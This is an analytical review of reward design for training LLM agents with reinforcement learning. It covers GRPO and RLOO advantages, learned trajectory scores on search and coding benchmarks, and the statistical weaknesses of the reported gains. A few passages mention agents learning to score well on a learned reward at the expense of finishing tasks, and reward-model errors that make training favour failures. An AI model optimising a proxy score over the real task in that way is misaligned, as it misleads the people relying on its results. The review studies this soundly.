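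For agents, this rule would remove much of the conflict between score and success. Suppose each policy in the earlier example has the same average score on its successes as on its failures. Policy A's average reward would be 0.60 × 1.12 = 0.67 and policy B's would be 0.50 × 1.24 = 0.62, so the more successful policy would rank higher. A large enough difference in average score could still reverse the order.

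Under this rule, near misses again earn no reward, so a group of eight failed attempts provides no training signal. The reasoning behind the rule is also weaker for agents, which can do careful work and still fail at the last step. The rule suits developers who mainly want to distinguish sound solutions from lucky guesses.

### Reducing the credit for bad steps

*Intern-S2-Preview* describes a method for agents that adjusts the advantages and leaves the reward unchanged. An automatic check marks messages with clear errors, such as a badly formatted tool call, an invalid argument or a repeated call. Each message has a weight w between −1 and 1. For every token in a message, the software multiplies the attempt's advantage by w if it is positive and leaves it unchanged if it is negative.

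Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73, but one of its tool calls is badly formatted. If that call has a weight of −0.5, its tokens get an advantage of −0.87, while the rest of the attempt keeps +1.73. Training can then discourage the formatting error while still reinforcing the rest of the attempt. However, good steps in a failed attempt are still discouraged, and the weights have no effect in groups where every attempt has the same result.

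This method uses fixed checks to find errors, so it gives more frequent feedback without a learned judgement of quality. However, the checks can penalise useful failures, such as a data-analysis agent's wrong guess at a column name. The Shanghai AI Laboratory reports that rewards generally rose or recovered during training on software, terminal and general tasks, but it doesn't compare training with and without the weights.

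*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small agent model from the recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a reward that combines the outcome with rubric scores for each turn, based on criteria such as whether the tool call was correct and how much useful information it added. During training, the rate of faulty actions fell by about 20% and the validation score rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. These figures compare the agent only with its own starting point, and training on outcomes alone might also have reduced errors and raised the score.

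The developers also chose fairly easy tasks with short trajectories, which they found made training steadier and gains larger for a small model. Easier tasks make groups of failures rarer, which reduces the need for a second source of reward.

An earlier stage, which trains reasoning, subtracts a penalty for long answers, scaled by the share of correct answers in the group. With a maximum penalty below 1, a correct answer always outranks a wrong one. When every answer in a group is wrong, the penalty is zero, so the model doesn't learn from length alone in that group. Developers could treat a learned score the same way, but they would again lose its signal in groups where every answer is wrong.

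### Keeping small differences small

λ cancels because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so another remedy is to leave out that division. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, do this when they train agents to research questions about images and text over as many as 75 rounds of tool use. A language model compares each final answer with a reference answer and gives a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for answers such as incomplete lists. The judge's scores vary slightly when it sees the same answer again, and dividing by the standard deviation could turn these small variations into large advantages.

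Tai and colleagues therefore use RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. In a group of two, rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 give advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, while rewards that differ by 0.02 give +0.02 and −0.02. GRPO would give +1 and −1 in both cases. They offer this as a reason for their choice, not as the result of an experiment comparing the two methods.

The next table shows the lowest and highest advantages each method gives for the same eight scores from 0.1 to 0.3, first if all eight attempts failed and then if all succeeded. λ is 0.3 where a method uses it. All the methods except the last divide by the standard deviation.

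| Method | Eight failures | Eight successes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the score | −1.41 to +1.41 | −1.41 to +1.41 |
| HERO's ranges | −1.41 to +1.41 | −1.41 to +1.41 |
| Crediting only successful attempts | 0 | −1.41 to +1.41 |
| Weighting positive advantages | 0 | 0 |
| Adding the score, with RLOO | −0.03 to +0.03 | −0.03 to +0.03 |

Only the last method lets the agent learn from failures while keeping the learned score's effect proportional to λ. A policy can still gain more from a higher average score than it loses from a lower success rate, so the method doesn't remove the conflict between score and success.

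RLOO also gives rare successes less weight than GRPO does. With a pass-or-fail reward and groups of eight, a lone success under RLOO gets an advantage of 1, which is 1.75 times what each success gets when half the group succeeds. Under GRPO, the same ratio is 2.65. RLOO's lower weighting makes training less erratic, but the agent learns less from each success on its hardest tasks.

Tai and colleagues add small penalties for wasteful behaviour. An unsuccessful attempt loses 0.1 each for stopping after very few tool calls, running out of tokens in a turn and repeating stock phrases. Successful attempts are exempt from these three penalties so that the agent can finish early or keep researching. Repeated searches reduce the reward by 0.1 in any attempt. The reward cannot fall below zero, so the penalties have no effect on an answer that earned no credit, and the agent learns nothing about wasted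 effort from a group of completely wrong answers.

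## The test on search and reasoning agents

Fan and colleagues tested whether a holistic score produces a better agent by training Qwen3-8B through reinforcement learning with and without one. Both agents started from the same fine-tuned model. The rule-only agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other agent, Reagent-R, received the same reward plus 0.3 times Agent-RRM's score for its trajectory.

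The paper's main text gives a batch size of 32 and its appendix gives 64, so over 300 training steps each agent probably trained on between 9,600 and 19,200 questions, at most 3% of the 709,000 available. In the tests, an agent could make up to 30 tool calls per question, and another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared its final answer with the reference answer. Agent-RRM did not mark the answers, so Reagent-R could not do well merely by working in a way that Agent-RRM scored too highly.

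### Results on twelve benchmarks

GAIA, WebWalkerQA, Humanity's Last Exam and xbench-DeepSearch require long searches or specialist knowledge. Questions in HotpotQA, 2Wiki, Bamboogle and MuSiQue require combining facts from several documents. The other four benchmarks are mathematics tests, from competition problems (AIME24 and AIME25) to school word problems (GSM8K).

| Benchmark | Questions | Rule only | Reagent-R | Change in points | Change in questions | Standard error in points |
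|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (text) | 103 | 34.0% | 36.9% | +2.9 | +3 | 6.7 |
| WebWalkerQA | 680 | 43.5% | 45.3% | +1.8 | +12 | 2.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 500 | 6.8% | 10.0% | +3.2 | +16 | 1.8 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 100 | 32.0% | 41.0% | +9.0 | +9 | 6.8 |
| HotpotQA | 200? | 65.8% | 67.9% | +2.1 | about +4 | 4.7 |
| 2Wiki | 200? | 77.0% | 79.0% | +2.0 | about +4 | 4.1 |
| Bamboogle | 125 | 61.6% | 72.8% | +11.2 | +14 | 5.9 |
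| MuSiQue | 200? | 28.1% | 28.3% | +0.2 | less than 1 | 4.5 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 50.0% | 53.3% | +3.3 | +1 | 12.9 |
| AIME25 | 30 | 43.3% | 50.0% | +6.7 | +2 | 12.9 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 90.8% | 92.2% | +1.4 | +7 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.5% | 94.1% | −0.4 | −5 or −6 | 0.9 |

Fan and colleagues give question counts only for GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. The counts for AIME, MATH500 and WebWalkerQA come from *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025), whose evaluation Fan and colleagues largely follow. xbench lists 100 questions in the October 2025 edition of its DeepSearch test, which is consistent with the whole-number scores above.

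The table has question marks because the customary test size for HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue, 200 questions, does not fit all of these scores. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one paper that uses this size. A score of 65.8%, for instance, would require 131.6 correct answers out of 200. Fan and colleagues may have given partial credit or used larger sets. MuSiQue's full development set has 2,417 questions, according to *Erase to Improve* (2025). On that set, a gain of 0.2 points would be about five questions, with a standard error of 1.3 points.

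The standard error in the table is a rough measure of how far chance alone could separate two equally good agents. For success rates p₁ and p₂ on n questions, it is

√( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n )

None of the twelve changes is larger than two standard errors, a threshold that chance alone exceeds only about 5% of the time. Bamboogle comes closest, at 1.9 standard errors, followed by Humanity's Last Exam at 1.8.

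Both agents answered the same questions, but this formula treats them as if they had answered different ones. Some questions are easy or hard for both agents, so the true standard errors are probably smaller, by an amount that depends on how often the agents disagreed. If Reagent-R solved 22 Bamboogle questions that the rule-only agent missed, and missed 8 that it solved, the net gain of 14 would be about 2.6 standard errors (14/√30). If those counts were 40 and 26, the same gain would be only about 1.7 standard errors (14/√66). Fan and colleagues report only totals, so readers cannot do this calculation.

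The paper states that Reagent-R outperforms the rule-only agent "across all benchmarks", but its table shows Reagent-R scoring slightly lower on GSM8K. The difference is well within what chance could produce, and an agent that already solves 94.5% of the questions has little room to improve.

The GAIA results are also mixed. On the easiest of the three levels, Reagent-R solved 20 of 39 questions, while the rule-only agent solved 16. On level 2, Reagent-R solved 16 of 52 and the rule-only agent solved 19. On level 3, Reagent-R solved two of 12 and the rule-only agent solved none. These differences are too small to show whether the score helps more with easy or hard tasks.

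Averaged over the twelve benchmarks, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 43.4%, the rule-only agent 52.3% and Reagent-R 55.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came without the learned score. Fan and colleagues don't report results for the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the rule-only agent's 8.9-point gain came from fine-tuning and how much from the rule-based reward.

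The rule-only agent seems to have been a reasonable baseline. A poorly trained one would make the learned score look better than it is. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Qwen3-8B trained with plain GRPO scored 32.0% on GAIA and 20.0% on xbench, below the rule-only agent's 34.0% and 32.0%. The two projects used different data and tools, so the comparison is rough.

The same work introduces ARPO, a method that starts extra attempts from points where the agent becomes uncertain after a tool call. Using only rule-based rewards, ARPO raised the GAIA score from 32.0% to 38.8%, a gain of seven questions, compared with a gain of three from Reagent-R's learned score. Changing how the agent explores can therefore improve results on this benchmark at least as much as adding a reward model.

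### What eleven gains out of twelve can show

If two agents were equally good and each benchmark were a fair coin toss, a given agent would win at least 11 of the 12 about 0.3% of the time. On the nine benchmarks whose sizes are fairly certain, Reagent-R solved 58 or 59 more of the 3,387 questions than the rule-only model, a difference of about two standard errors. The finished Reagent-R model is thus probably somewhat better than the finished rule-only model, although no single benchmark is enough to show this.

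The agent's improvement may not be due to the learned score, because chance affects training as well as testing. The software draws questions and tokens at random, and an agent that happens to find a good search habit early will keep using it for the rest of the run. All twelve benchmarks test the same model, so such luck would raise many scores at once. The twelve results therefore count as only one comparison when judging the training method. Fan and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars in the main text or the appendix.

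The effect of chance during training varies between projects. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a language model several times, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the data and some starting values. The variance between runs was about twice the usual sampling variance from a limited number of test questions. If the same were true here, the uncertainty on Bamboogle would be at least 10 points, almost as much as the 11.2-point gain.

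By contrast, three training runs in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) differed by only about 0.3 points. Neither project trained search agents. iStar, which did train agents by reinforcement learning, varied by about 2.8 points between runs on WebShop. Variation of that size could explain many of Reagent-R's smaller gains, but by itself it probably would not explain the gains on Bamboogle and xbench.

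The AIME results are especially uncertain because a single question is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that AIME24 scores varied by up to 15 points. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. With eight answers per question, the score of one fixed model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. With 32 answers, the standard deviations in *Consensus as Privileged Context* were 0.7 to 1.2 points.

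If the answers are independent, these figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 7 points when each question is answered once. Fan and colleagues' AIME scores all correspond to a whole number of questions out of 30, which suggests that they scored one answer per question. Reagent-R's gains of one question on AIME24 and two on AIME25 are therefore no evidence of better mathematical reasoning.

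### How much weight to give the score

Fan and colleagues also trained agents with different values of λ and tested them on AIME24 (30 questions) and xbench (100 questions). As λ increased, performance rose, levelled off between 0.2 and 0.4, and fell slightly at 0.5. The researchers suggest that too high a weight trains the agent to do well on intermediate steps at the expense of finishing the task. Adding a quality score does carry that risk, but these tests are too small to show that it caused the fall, since one more wrong answer on AIME24 would lower the score by 3.3 points.

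AIME24 and xbench are also among the twelve benchmarks in the main comparison. If Fan and colleagues chose λ = 0.3 from these results, Reagent-R was tuned on two of its test benchmarks, while the rule-only agent had no such setting to tune. The advantage is probably small because several values of λ did about equally well. Leaving out both benchmarks lowers the average gain from 3.6 points to 3.1.

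If much of the learning came from groups with a uniform result, where λ cancels, performance would plateau over a wide range of λ. But if all of the gain came from those groups, a very small λ would work as well as 0.3, and performance would not rise gradually before the plateau. The rise suggests that the score also helped in mixed groups, although the evidence is again weak because the two tests contain few questions.

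### Reagent-C: a second attempt with a critique

Fan and colleagues also tested Agent-RRM's critiques separately from its scores. In Reagent-C, the untrained Qwen3-8B attempts a question, Agent-RRM critiques the attempt, and Qwen3-8B tries again with the question, its first attempt and the critique as input. Neither model's weights change. The result is the score of the second attempt.

The table also includes Reagent-U, which uses both scores and critiques during training.

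| Benchmark | Untrained | Reagent-C | Reagent-U | Reagent-U minus rule only | Reagent-U minus Reagent-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (text) | 21.4% | 25.2% | 43.7% | +9.7 | +6.8 |
| WebWalkerQA | 29.0% | 35.5% | 46.2% | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.0% | 4.6% | 10.8% | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 9.0% | 15.0% | 43.0% | +11.0 | +2.0 |
| HotpotQA | 52.0% | 61.0% | 68.1% | +2.3 | +0.2 |
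| 2Wiki | 58.0% | 68.9% | 78.8% | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Bamboogle | 53.6% | 61.6% | 76.8% | +15.2 | +4.0 |
| MuSiQue | 22.1% | 25.0% | 31.3% | +3.2 | +3.0 |
| AIME24 | 46.7% | 56.7% | 60.0% | +10.0 | +6.7 |
| AIME25 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% | +6.7 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.8% | +3.0 | +1.6 |
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 94.9% | 95.1% | +0.6 | +1.0 |

Reagent-C beat the untrained model on all twelve benchmarks. Its gains averaged 7.7 points on the four benchmarks that combine facts from documents and 5.1 points in mathematics, although Fan and colleagues describe the mathematics gains as especially large. On WebWalkerQA, the scores of the untrained model and Reagent-C are consistent with testing on a 200-question subset, while those of the trained agents are consistent with testing on all 680 questions. Comparisons between these two pairs of scores are therefore less reliable on that benchmark.

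Fan and colleagues conclude that Agent-RRM can diagnose mistakes without knowing the right answer. The Tunguska example supports this, since the agent found the correct yield after the critique advised it to open the Britannica page. But Reagent-C also gives the agent a second chance, and a model that rereads its own work may correct it without advice. In the four painters example, the agent fixed the wrong division even though the critique had missed it. Measuring the value of the critiques would require comparing Reagent-C with an agent that rereads its first attempt and tries again without a critique.

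Reagent-C did better than Reagent-R on AIME24, MATH500 and GSM8K, even though its model had no extra training. For mathematics, a second attempt may therefore improve results as much as the whole training procedure. But it takes more computation each time someone uses the agent, because the agent does the task twice and Agent-RRM has to process the first attempt.

### Reagent-U: learning from scores and critiques

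Reagent-U moves the critiques into training. The agent makes eight attempts at a question, Agent-RRM critiques each one, and the agent makes eight second attempts with access to the critiques. All 16 trajectories receive the combined reward and form one group, so GRPO compares first and second attempts with one another. In the tests, Reagent-U makes only one attempt and receives no critique.

Reagent-U beat the rule-only agent on every benchmark, by an average of 5.9 points. Its gain was about 2.6 standard errors on Bamboogle and about 2.2 on Humanity's Last Exam. Reagent-R, which tests the holistic score alone, gained less. Reagent-U beat it on ten benchmarks, tied with it on AIME25 and was slightly behind on 2Wiki. In their abstract, Fan and colleagues highlight Reagent-U's scores of 43.7% on GAIA and 46.2% on WebWalkerQA.

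Besides the critiques, Reagent-U has the advantage of learning from 16 trajectories per question instead of eight. If all the agents trained for 300 steps, as the appendix suggests, Reagent-U learned from twice as many trajectories as either of the others. Its larger groups are also more likely to contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 5%, the chance of such a mix is 56% instead of 34%, and it would be 71% if the critiques raised the success rate of second attempts to 10%. The agent would then learn more from the rule-based reward, even without a learned score.

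Pooling the attempts also changes the advantage a first attempt gets. If two of the eight first attempts and four of the eight second attempts succeed, the pool has a mean reward of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, ignoring the learned score. A successful first attempt then gets an advantage of +1.29, instead of the +1.73 it would get in a group of first attempts alone, and a failed one gets −0.77 instead of −0.58.

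First attempts therefore have an average advantage of −0.26 and second attempts +0.26. Shifting all first attempts by the same amount should, on average, barely change which of them training favours, but it adds noise. The agent also practises using critiques that it will never see in the tests. Reagent-U's results suggest that some of what it learns from this practice carries over to first attempts, or that the additional experience outweighs these drawbacks.

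The experiments include an agent with neither scores nor critiques, one with scores, and one with both. They don't include an agent trained on critique-guided second attempts with only a rule-based reward, which would show whether the score still helps once Reagent-U has the critiques. They also lack a rule-only agent with 16 ordinary attempts per question, which would show how much of Reagent-U's gain comes from training on more attempts.

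### Why Reagent-R might have done better

One explanation for Reagent-R's gain is that the learned score gave the agent something to learn from in groups where every attempt had the same result. Fan and colleagues don't report how common these groups were, but Liu and colleagues counted them when they trained search agents from the same Qwen3-8B, also with eight attempts per question. All the attempts had the same rule-based reward in 40.7% of groups. They were all correct in 23.5% of groups, all wrong in 14.3%, and all given the same partial score in 2.9%. These ties occurred even though the rule gave partial credit for words that an answer shared with the reference.

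Liu and colleagues tried several ways of using such groups. In their method, ARBOR, a language model compares better and worse trajectories for a question and writes criteria for good search behaviour, such as searching for an entity under its standard name. ARBOR keeps criteria that distinguish between trajectories and don't conflict with correctness, merges similar ones, and reuses them on other questions. A judge then compares pairs of trajectories on two criteria at a time, and the results add a small amount to the rule-based reward.

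The table gives average accuracy on Bamboogle, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2Wiki for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reward with GRPO | 55.6% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| Discarding uniform groups | 56.1% | 56.7% | 59.1% |
| Adding a holistic rating | 56.9% | 56.9% | 56.7% |
| Adding scores from criteria used once | 58.6% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
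| ARBOR | 59.6% | 61.1% | 62.8% |

In about 42% of the 8B agent's groups where every attempt had previously received the same reward, ARBOR gave attempts rewards that were not all the same, and the agent's accuracy rose by 4.2 points. This supports the idea that agents can learn from such groups, but the gain may have come from mixed groups, where ARBOR also changed the rewards.

The holistic rating is the closest of these methods to Agent-RRM's score. For each question, a language model wrote five to ten criteria after seeing the correct answer but none of the agent's attempts, and a judge used them to rate each trajectory from 1 to 10. This rating did not help the 8B agent and lowered the 14B agent's accuracy by 4.1 points. A score can therefore separate the attempts in a uniform group without improving the agent. This failure does not rule out a benefit from Agent-RRM, because criteria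 written from the correct answer may mostly repeat the check on the final answer, whereas Agent-RRM evaluates reasoning and tool use.

The ARBOR comparison has some of the same weaknesses as Reagent-R's. Liu and colleagues averaged five evaluations of each agent, which reduces noise in the tests, but they do not report repeated training runs. Their main accuracy measure also comes from Qwen3-Plus, the model that supplied the process scores. The 8B agent's gain was still 4.0 points when a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers, and 2.0 points under the stricter test of an exact match with the reference answer.

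*Guided by Trajectories* (2026) also reports a benefit from scoring whole trajectories, in models that reason with tools. During GRPO training, the validation score rose steadily with a trajectory reward, but fluctuated and improved more slowly without it. The extra reward may have helped by differentiating attempts in groups where every outcome reward was the same, but with only two training curves, a lucky run could also explain the difference.

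Another explanation for Reagent-R's gain is that it learned indirectly from a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, because Agent-RRM was trained on that model's judgements. The rule-only agent had no access to them. If the judgements reflect when an agent should open a page instead of trusting a search snippet, for example, Reagent-R could learn some of this through Agent-RRM's scores. The experiment would then show that help from a larger model is useful, but not that a denser reward is.

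ARBOR also depends on an outside model, so it doesn't rule this out. But the holistic rating in the same experiments came from an outside language model too, and it failed to improve the 8B and 14B agents. Neither access to a capable judge nor filling in uniform groups guarantees a gain.

The last explanation is that Reagent-R simply had a luckier training run, which only repeated runs can test.

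### A control that would separate the explanations

The most useful control would be a third agent whose reward model learned nothing from GPT-OSS-120B. Researchers could again train the reward model from Qwen3-8B on the same trajectories, but to predict whether each final answer was correct, the way SWE-RM learns from test results. The third agent would then train with the rule-based reward plus 0.3 times this prediction.

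Its reward would be as dense as Reagent-R's and would also distinguish between attempts in uniform groups. If it did as well as Reagent-R, the larger model's judgments would be unnecessary. If it did no better than the rule-only agent while Reagent-R kept its lead, the gain would probably come from what Agent-RRM learned from GPT-OSS-120B. Each agent would need several training runs, because chance could explain the results if runs of the same agent varied as much as the agents differed from one another.

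This control would still not show whether the score helps in uniform groups or in mixed ones. To find out, researchers could train one version of Reagent-R with the score only in uniform groups and another with it only in mixed groups. A simpler test would be to shuffle Agent-RRM's scores among the attempts in each group. Shuffling keeps the rewards equally varied but removes their connection to the quality of the work, so an agent trained on shuffled scores should lose the gain if the content of the scores matters. According to Reagent's *README.md*, the training and evaluation scripts are in its public repository, so other researchers could run these tests without rebuilding the system.

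## The tests on coding agents

SWE-RM is a reward model for software repair that learned from unit test results instead of a larger model's judgments. It predicts whether an attempt will pass its tests, and Shum and colleagues used its scores to train a coding agent. Software repair is a demanding test for a learned reward because unit tests already work fairly well, so the score is useful only if it adds something to them.

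### What unit tests miss

A software-repair agent receives a bug report and a copy of the program, and the rule-based reward is 1 if its patch passes the tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and concludes that running the tests is the most faithful reward for this work wherever tests exist. It recommends learned scores only as a supplement. This advice is based on how earlier researchers designed rewards, not on experiments comparing rewards.

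Many bugs have no suitable test, so developers cannot use them for this kind of training. Existing tests can be too strict or unrelated to the bug, and Shum and colleagues add that many are generated by language models and not rigorously checked. For instance, a test might require an exact error message that isn't in the bug report, or cover so few cases that an incomplete patch passes.

A learned score can compensate for an overly strict test. Suppose four of eight attempts fix a bug, but the test accepts only the one that happened to use the expected error message. With the test alone, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other three fixes get −0.38, the same as the four bad patches. If a reward model gives fixes 0.8 and bad patches 0.2, and developers add this score to the test result, the accepted fix gets +2.24, the rejected fixes get +0.33 and the bad patches get −0.81,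 so training reinforces all four fixes.

Running tests also takes a lot of computing power, because each attempt needs its own copy of the program and its surrounding software. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one training step can require 512 of these environments at once. Its training runs each took six to eight days on at least 64 graphics processors. These demands may explain why none of the three projects discussed below reports repeating a training run.

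### Four rewards for the same agent

Shum and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on agent trajectories, starting from the same model used to build SWE-RM. They then trained four agents, each with a different reward, allowing 16 attempts per bug and up to 100 rounds of interaction per attempt. One agent learned from tests alone, one from SWE-RM's score alone, and one from both. The fourth learned only from the score of a weaker reward model, which the paper describes as poorly calibrated.

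On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with both rewards solved 54.8% of the 500 tasks, and the agent trained with tests alone solved 51.8%, a difference of 15 tasks. The researchers also tested all four agents on three other sets of software problems and on Terminal Bench, which covers a wider range of command-line work.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
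|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and score | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Score alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Weaker reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The combination did best on all five benchmarks, but by small margins. The Terminal Bench scores are consistent with 80 tasks, of which the four agents would have solved 26, 25, 24 and 12. If SWE-bench Live (Lite) has 300 tasks, and the two remaining benchmarks have 300 and 400 as their scores suggest, the agent trained with the combination solved about 37 more of the 1,580 tasks than the agent trained with tests alone. That difference is roughly 1.5 standard errors, or somewhat more given that both agents attempted the same tasks. As with Reagent-R, all five results come from the same two trained agents, so a lucky training run could have raised all five.

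The learning curves show a clearer difference between the rewards. The agent trained with tests alone improved slowly at first and soon reached a plateau. The agent trained with the score alone improved faster at first but levelled off below the agent trained with both. Shum and colleagues attribute the tests-only agent's plateau to sparse rewards and faulty tests, and the score-only agent's lower final level to errors in the score. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not test either.

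Early in training, the score probably helped by ranking attempts within groups that contained both successes and failures. The researchers had removed tasks that were too easy or too hard. If the agent solved the remaining tasks between 25% and 75% of the time, about 99% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained both. Groups in which every attempt had the same result were therefore probably not the main reason for the slow start. They would have become more common later, as the agent mastered more tasks.

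The combined reward also subtracts 0.5 when the agent does not finish, a penalty that does not depend on SWE-RM. The paper describes the tests-only reward as coming exclusively from test results, so learning to finish on time could account for part of the three-point gain. Training an agent with tests and this penalty, but without the learned score, would show how much.

The success of training on SWE-RM's score alone still depended on tests, because SWE-RM had learned from about 100,000 trajectories labelled by tests. Its score therefore reflects what those tests measured. SWE-RM learned partly from attempts at tasks in SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, two collections that also supplied the agent's training tasks. If some tasks were used to train both, SWE-RM's scores may have been more accurate during the agent's training than they would be on unfamiliar code.

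Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team built the reward model, SWE-RM, and trained the agents. Alibaba also made the underlying model. The benchmarks' own tests graded the final patches, so SWE-RM could not directly inflate its agent's results. But developers who work on both the reward model and the agent can adjust each to suit the other, and SWE-RM's scores may be less useful for another company's agent.

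### When a reward model makes training collapse

The agent trained with the weaker reward model averaged 14.5% over the four benchmarks in the table, compared with 25.9% for the agent trained with SWE-RM's score alone. Neither agent's reward used tests, so the difference reflects the quality of the scores. The table doesn't include the agent before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether training with the weaker scores made the agent worse or improved it only slightly.

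Similarly, training improved steadily with one early reward model (model A) and collapsed with another (model B), although the two were almost equally good at best-of-n selection.

Shum and colleagues plotted both models' scores for 32 attempts at each of eight tasks. Model A consistently scored successes high and failures low. Model B often did the opposite, so no threshold on its scores could separate successes from failures.

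The reward models differed in several aspects of their training.

| Reward model | Training examples | Successes to failures | Agents that made the attempts | Source of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20,000 | 2:1 | Qwen3-Coder and Claude | several collections |
| Model B | 20,000 | 1:4 | Claude | SWE-rebench |
| Weaker model in the four-way test | 5,000 | 1:2 | Claude | SWE-rebench |
| SWE-RM | about 100,000 | 2:1 | Qwen3-Coder and Claude | several collections |

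The weaker model was poorly calibrated, but it also had a lower AUC and about a twentieth of SWE-RM's training data. To separate the effects of calibration and ranking, researchers could change one model's calibration by rescaling its scores unevenly without changing their order, then train one agent with the original scores and another with the rescaled ones.

Shum and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, which may have worsened the collapse. They do not report whether a penalty would have prevented it.

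### A theoretical explanation and its limits

In an appendix, Shum and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They consider a simple form of reinforcement learning that moves the policy towards each attempt in proportion to its reward. Let c be 1 if an attempt is truly correct and 0 if it is not, let r be its learned score, and let g be the change that would make the policy more likely to repeat the attempt. The average changes to the policy are then

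- with perfect rewards: E[c × g]
- with learned scores: E[r × g]

where E means the average over the policy's attempts. The harm done by a reward model depends on the gap between these two averages. The researchers link the gap to three kinds of error, each with its own measure.

Best-of-n selection measures how often the highest-scoring attempt is a failure. Such an error would give the largest reward to an attempt that training should discourage. Models A and B made this error about equally often.

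AUC measures errors throughout the ranking. When a failure scores above a success, that pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Model B's AUC was 0.095 lower, so it put the failure above the success in nearly 10 more of every 100 success-failure pairs.

Poor calibration gives some attempts too much reward on average, so the policy moves too far towards whatever they have in common. The appendix derives this from a bias function,

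b(r) = (success rate of attempts with score r) − r

and concludes that a perfectly calibrated score, for which b is always zero, gives the same average change as perfect rewards.

The conclusion doesn't follow, as the earlier example of easy and hard tasks showed. The derivation mistakenly replaces each attempt's result with the success rate of all attempts with the same score. That is valid only if success is unrelated to the agent's behaviour among those attempts, but the relation between behaviour and success is what the agent is supposed to learn.

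Miscalibration does not always make the changes to the policy more variable, although the appendix also states that it does. For example, halving every score of a perfectly calibrated model makes the scores badly calibrated, but it also halves each change, so the variance falls to a quarter.

Shum and colleagues say that their analysis extends easily to GSPO and GRPO. But errors that shift or rescale every score in a group equally have no effect on training with these algorithms, so much of what calibration measures would no longer matter.

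Ranking errors do matter in these algorithms, but their size matters as well as their number. In a group of n attempts with k successes, the successes have a combined advantage of

k(n − k)/n × (average score of successes − average score of failures) / std

A few large errors can outweigh many small correct judgements. Suppose four successes score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and four failures score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The success scores higher in 9 of the 16 success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 0.56, which is better than chance. But the failures average 0.525 and the successes 0.375, so training favours the failures overall.

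The theory is a reasonable argument for looking beyond best-of-n selection, but it doesn't explain why training with model B collapsed. Ten more reversed pairs in every hundred could have slowed learning without causing a collapse. The collapse suggests that the errors grew as the agent changed, which the theory doesn't cover because it applies to only one fixed policy at a time.

### Sparse and denser rewards in Orchard

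Microsoft's Orchard project compared a sparse reward with two denser ones on the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The sparse reward came from the official tests, but Peng and colleagues changed how they selected the attempts in each group. The model attempted each task 16 times, and they kept eight attempts, including three to five successes where possible. This avoids groups in which every attempt has the same result, as well as the noise from groups with only one success.

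This selection makes a large difference on moderately hard tasks, though it requires twice as many attempts. If an agent succeeds 25% of the time, eight attempts include three to five successes about 32% of the time. Choosing the eight from 16 attempts raises the chance of getting such a group to about 80%. Selection helps much less on very hard tasks. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, the chance is only 4%, even with 16 attempts.

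One of the denser rewards came from a much larger teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The teacher assigned a probability to each token the agent had written, and training moved the agent's probabilities towards the teacher's. This reward is dense in time because every token receives its own signal. However, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities can be extreme. If the agent gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gave it 0.0001, the logarithm is 6.9. Peng and colleagues made training steadier by comparing the agent's probability with the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the value to 0.69 in this example.

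The other reward was the rubric-based score for the whole attempt, which depends mostly on careful checking. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with each reward, averaged over three evaluations.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| Teacher signal alone | 66.1% |
| Tests, with balanced groups | 69.1% |
| Tests and teacher signal, without balanced groups | 69.3% |
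| Rubric-based reward | 69.7% |

The model contributed much more than the rubric to the headline result of 69.7%. The model already solved 61.4% of the tasks before this training, and the sparse reward raised that to 69.1%. The rubric added at most the last 0.6 points, or three tasks. On an older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the project reached 64.3% after fine-tuning and 67.5% after reinforcement learning. The starting models were different, so the gap between 67.5% and 69.7% is weak evidence about the rewards.

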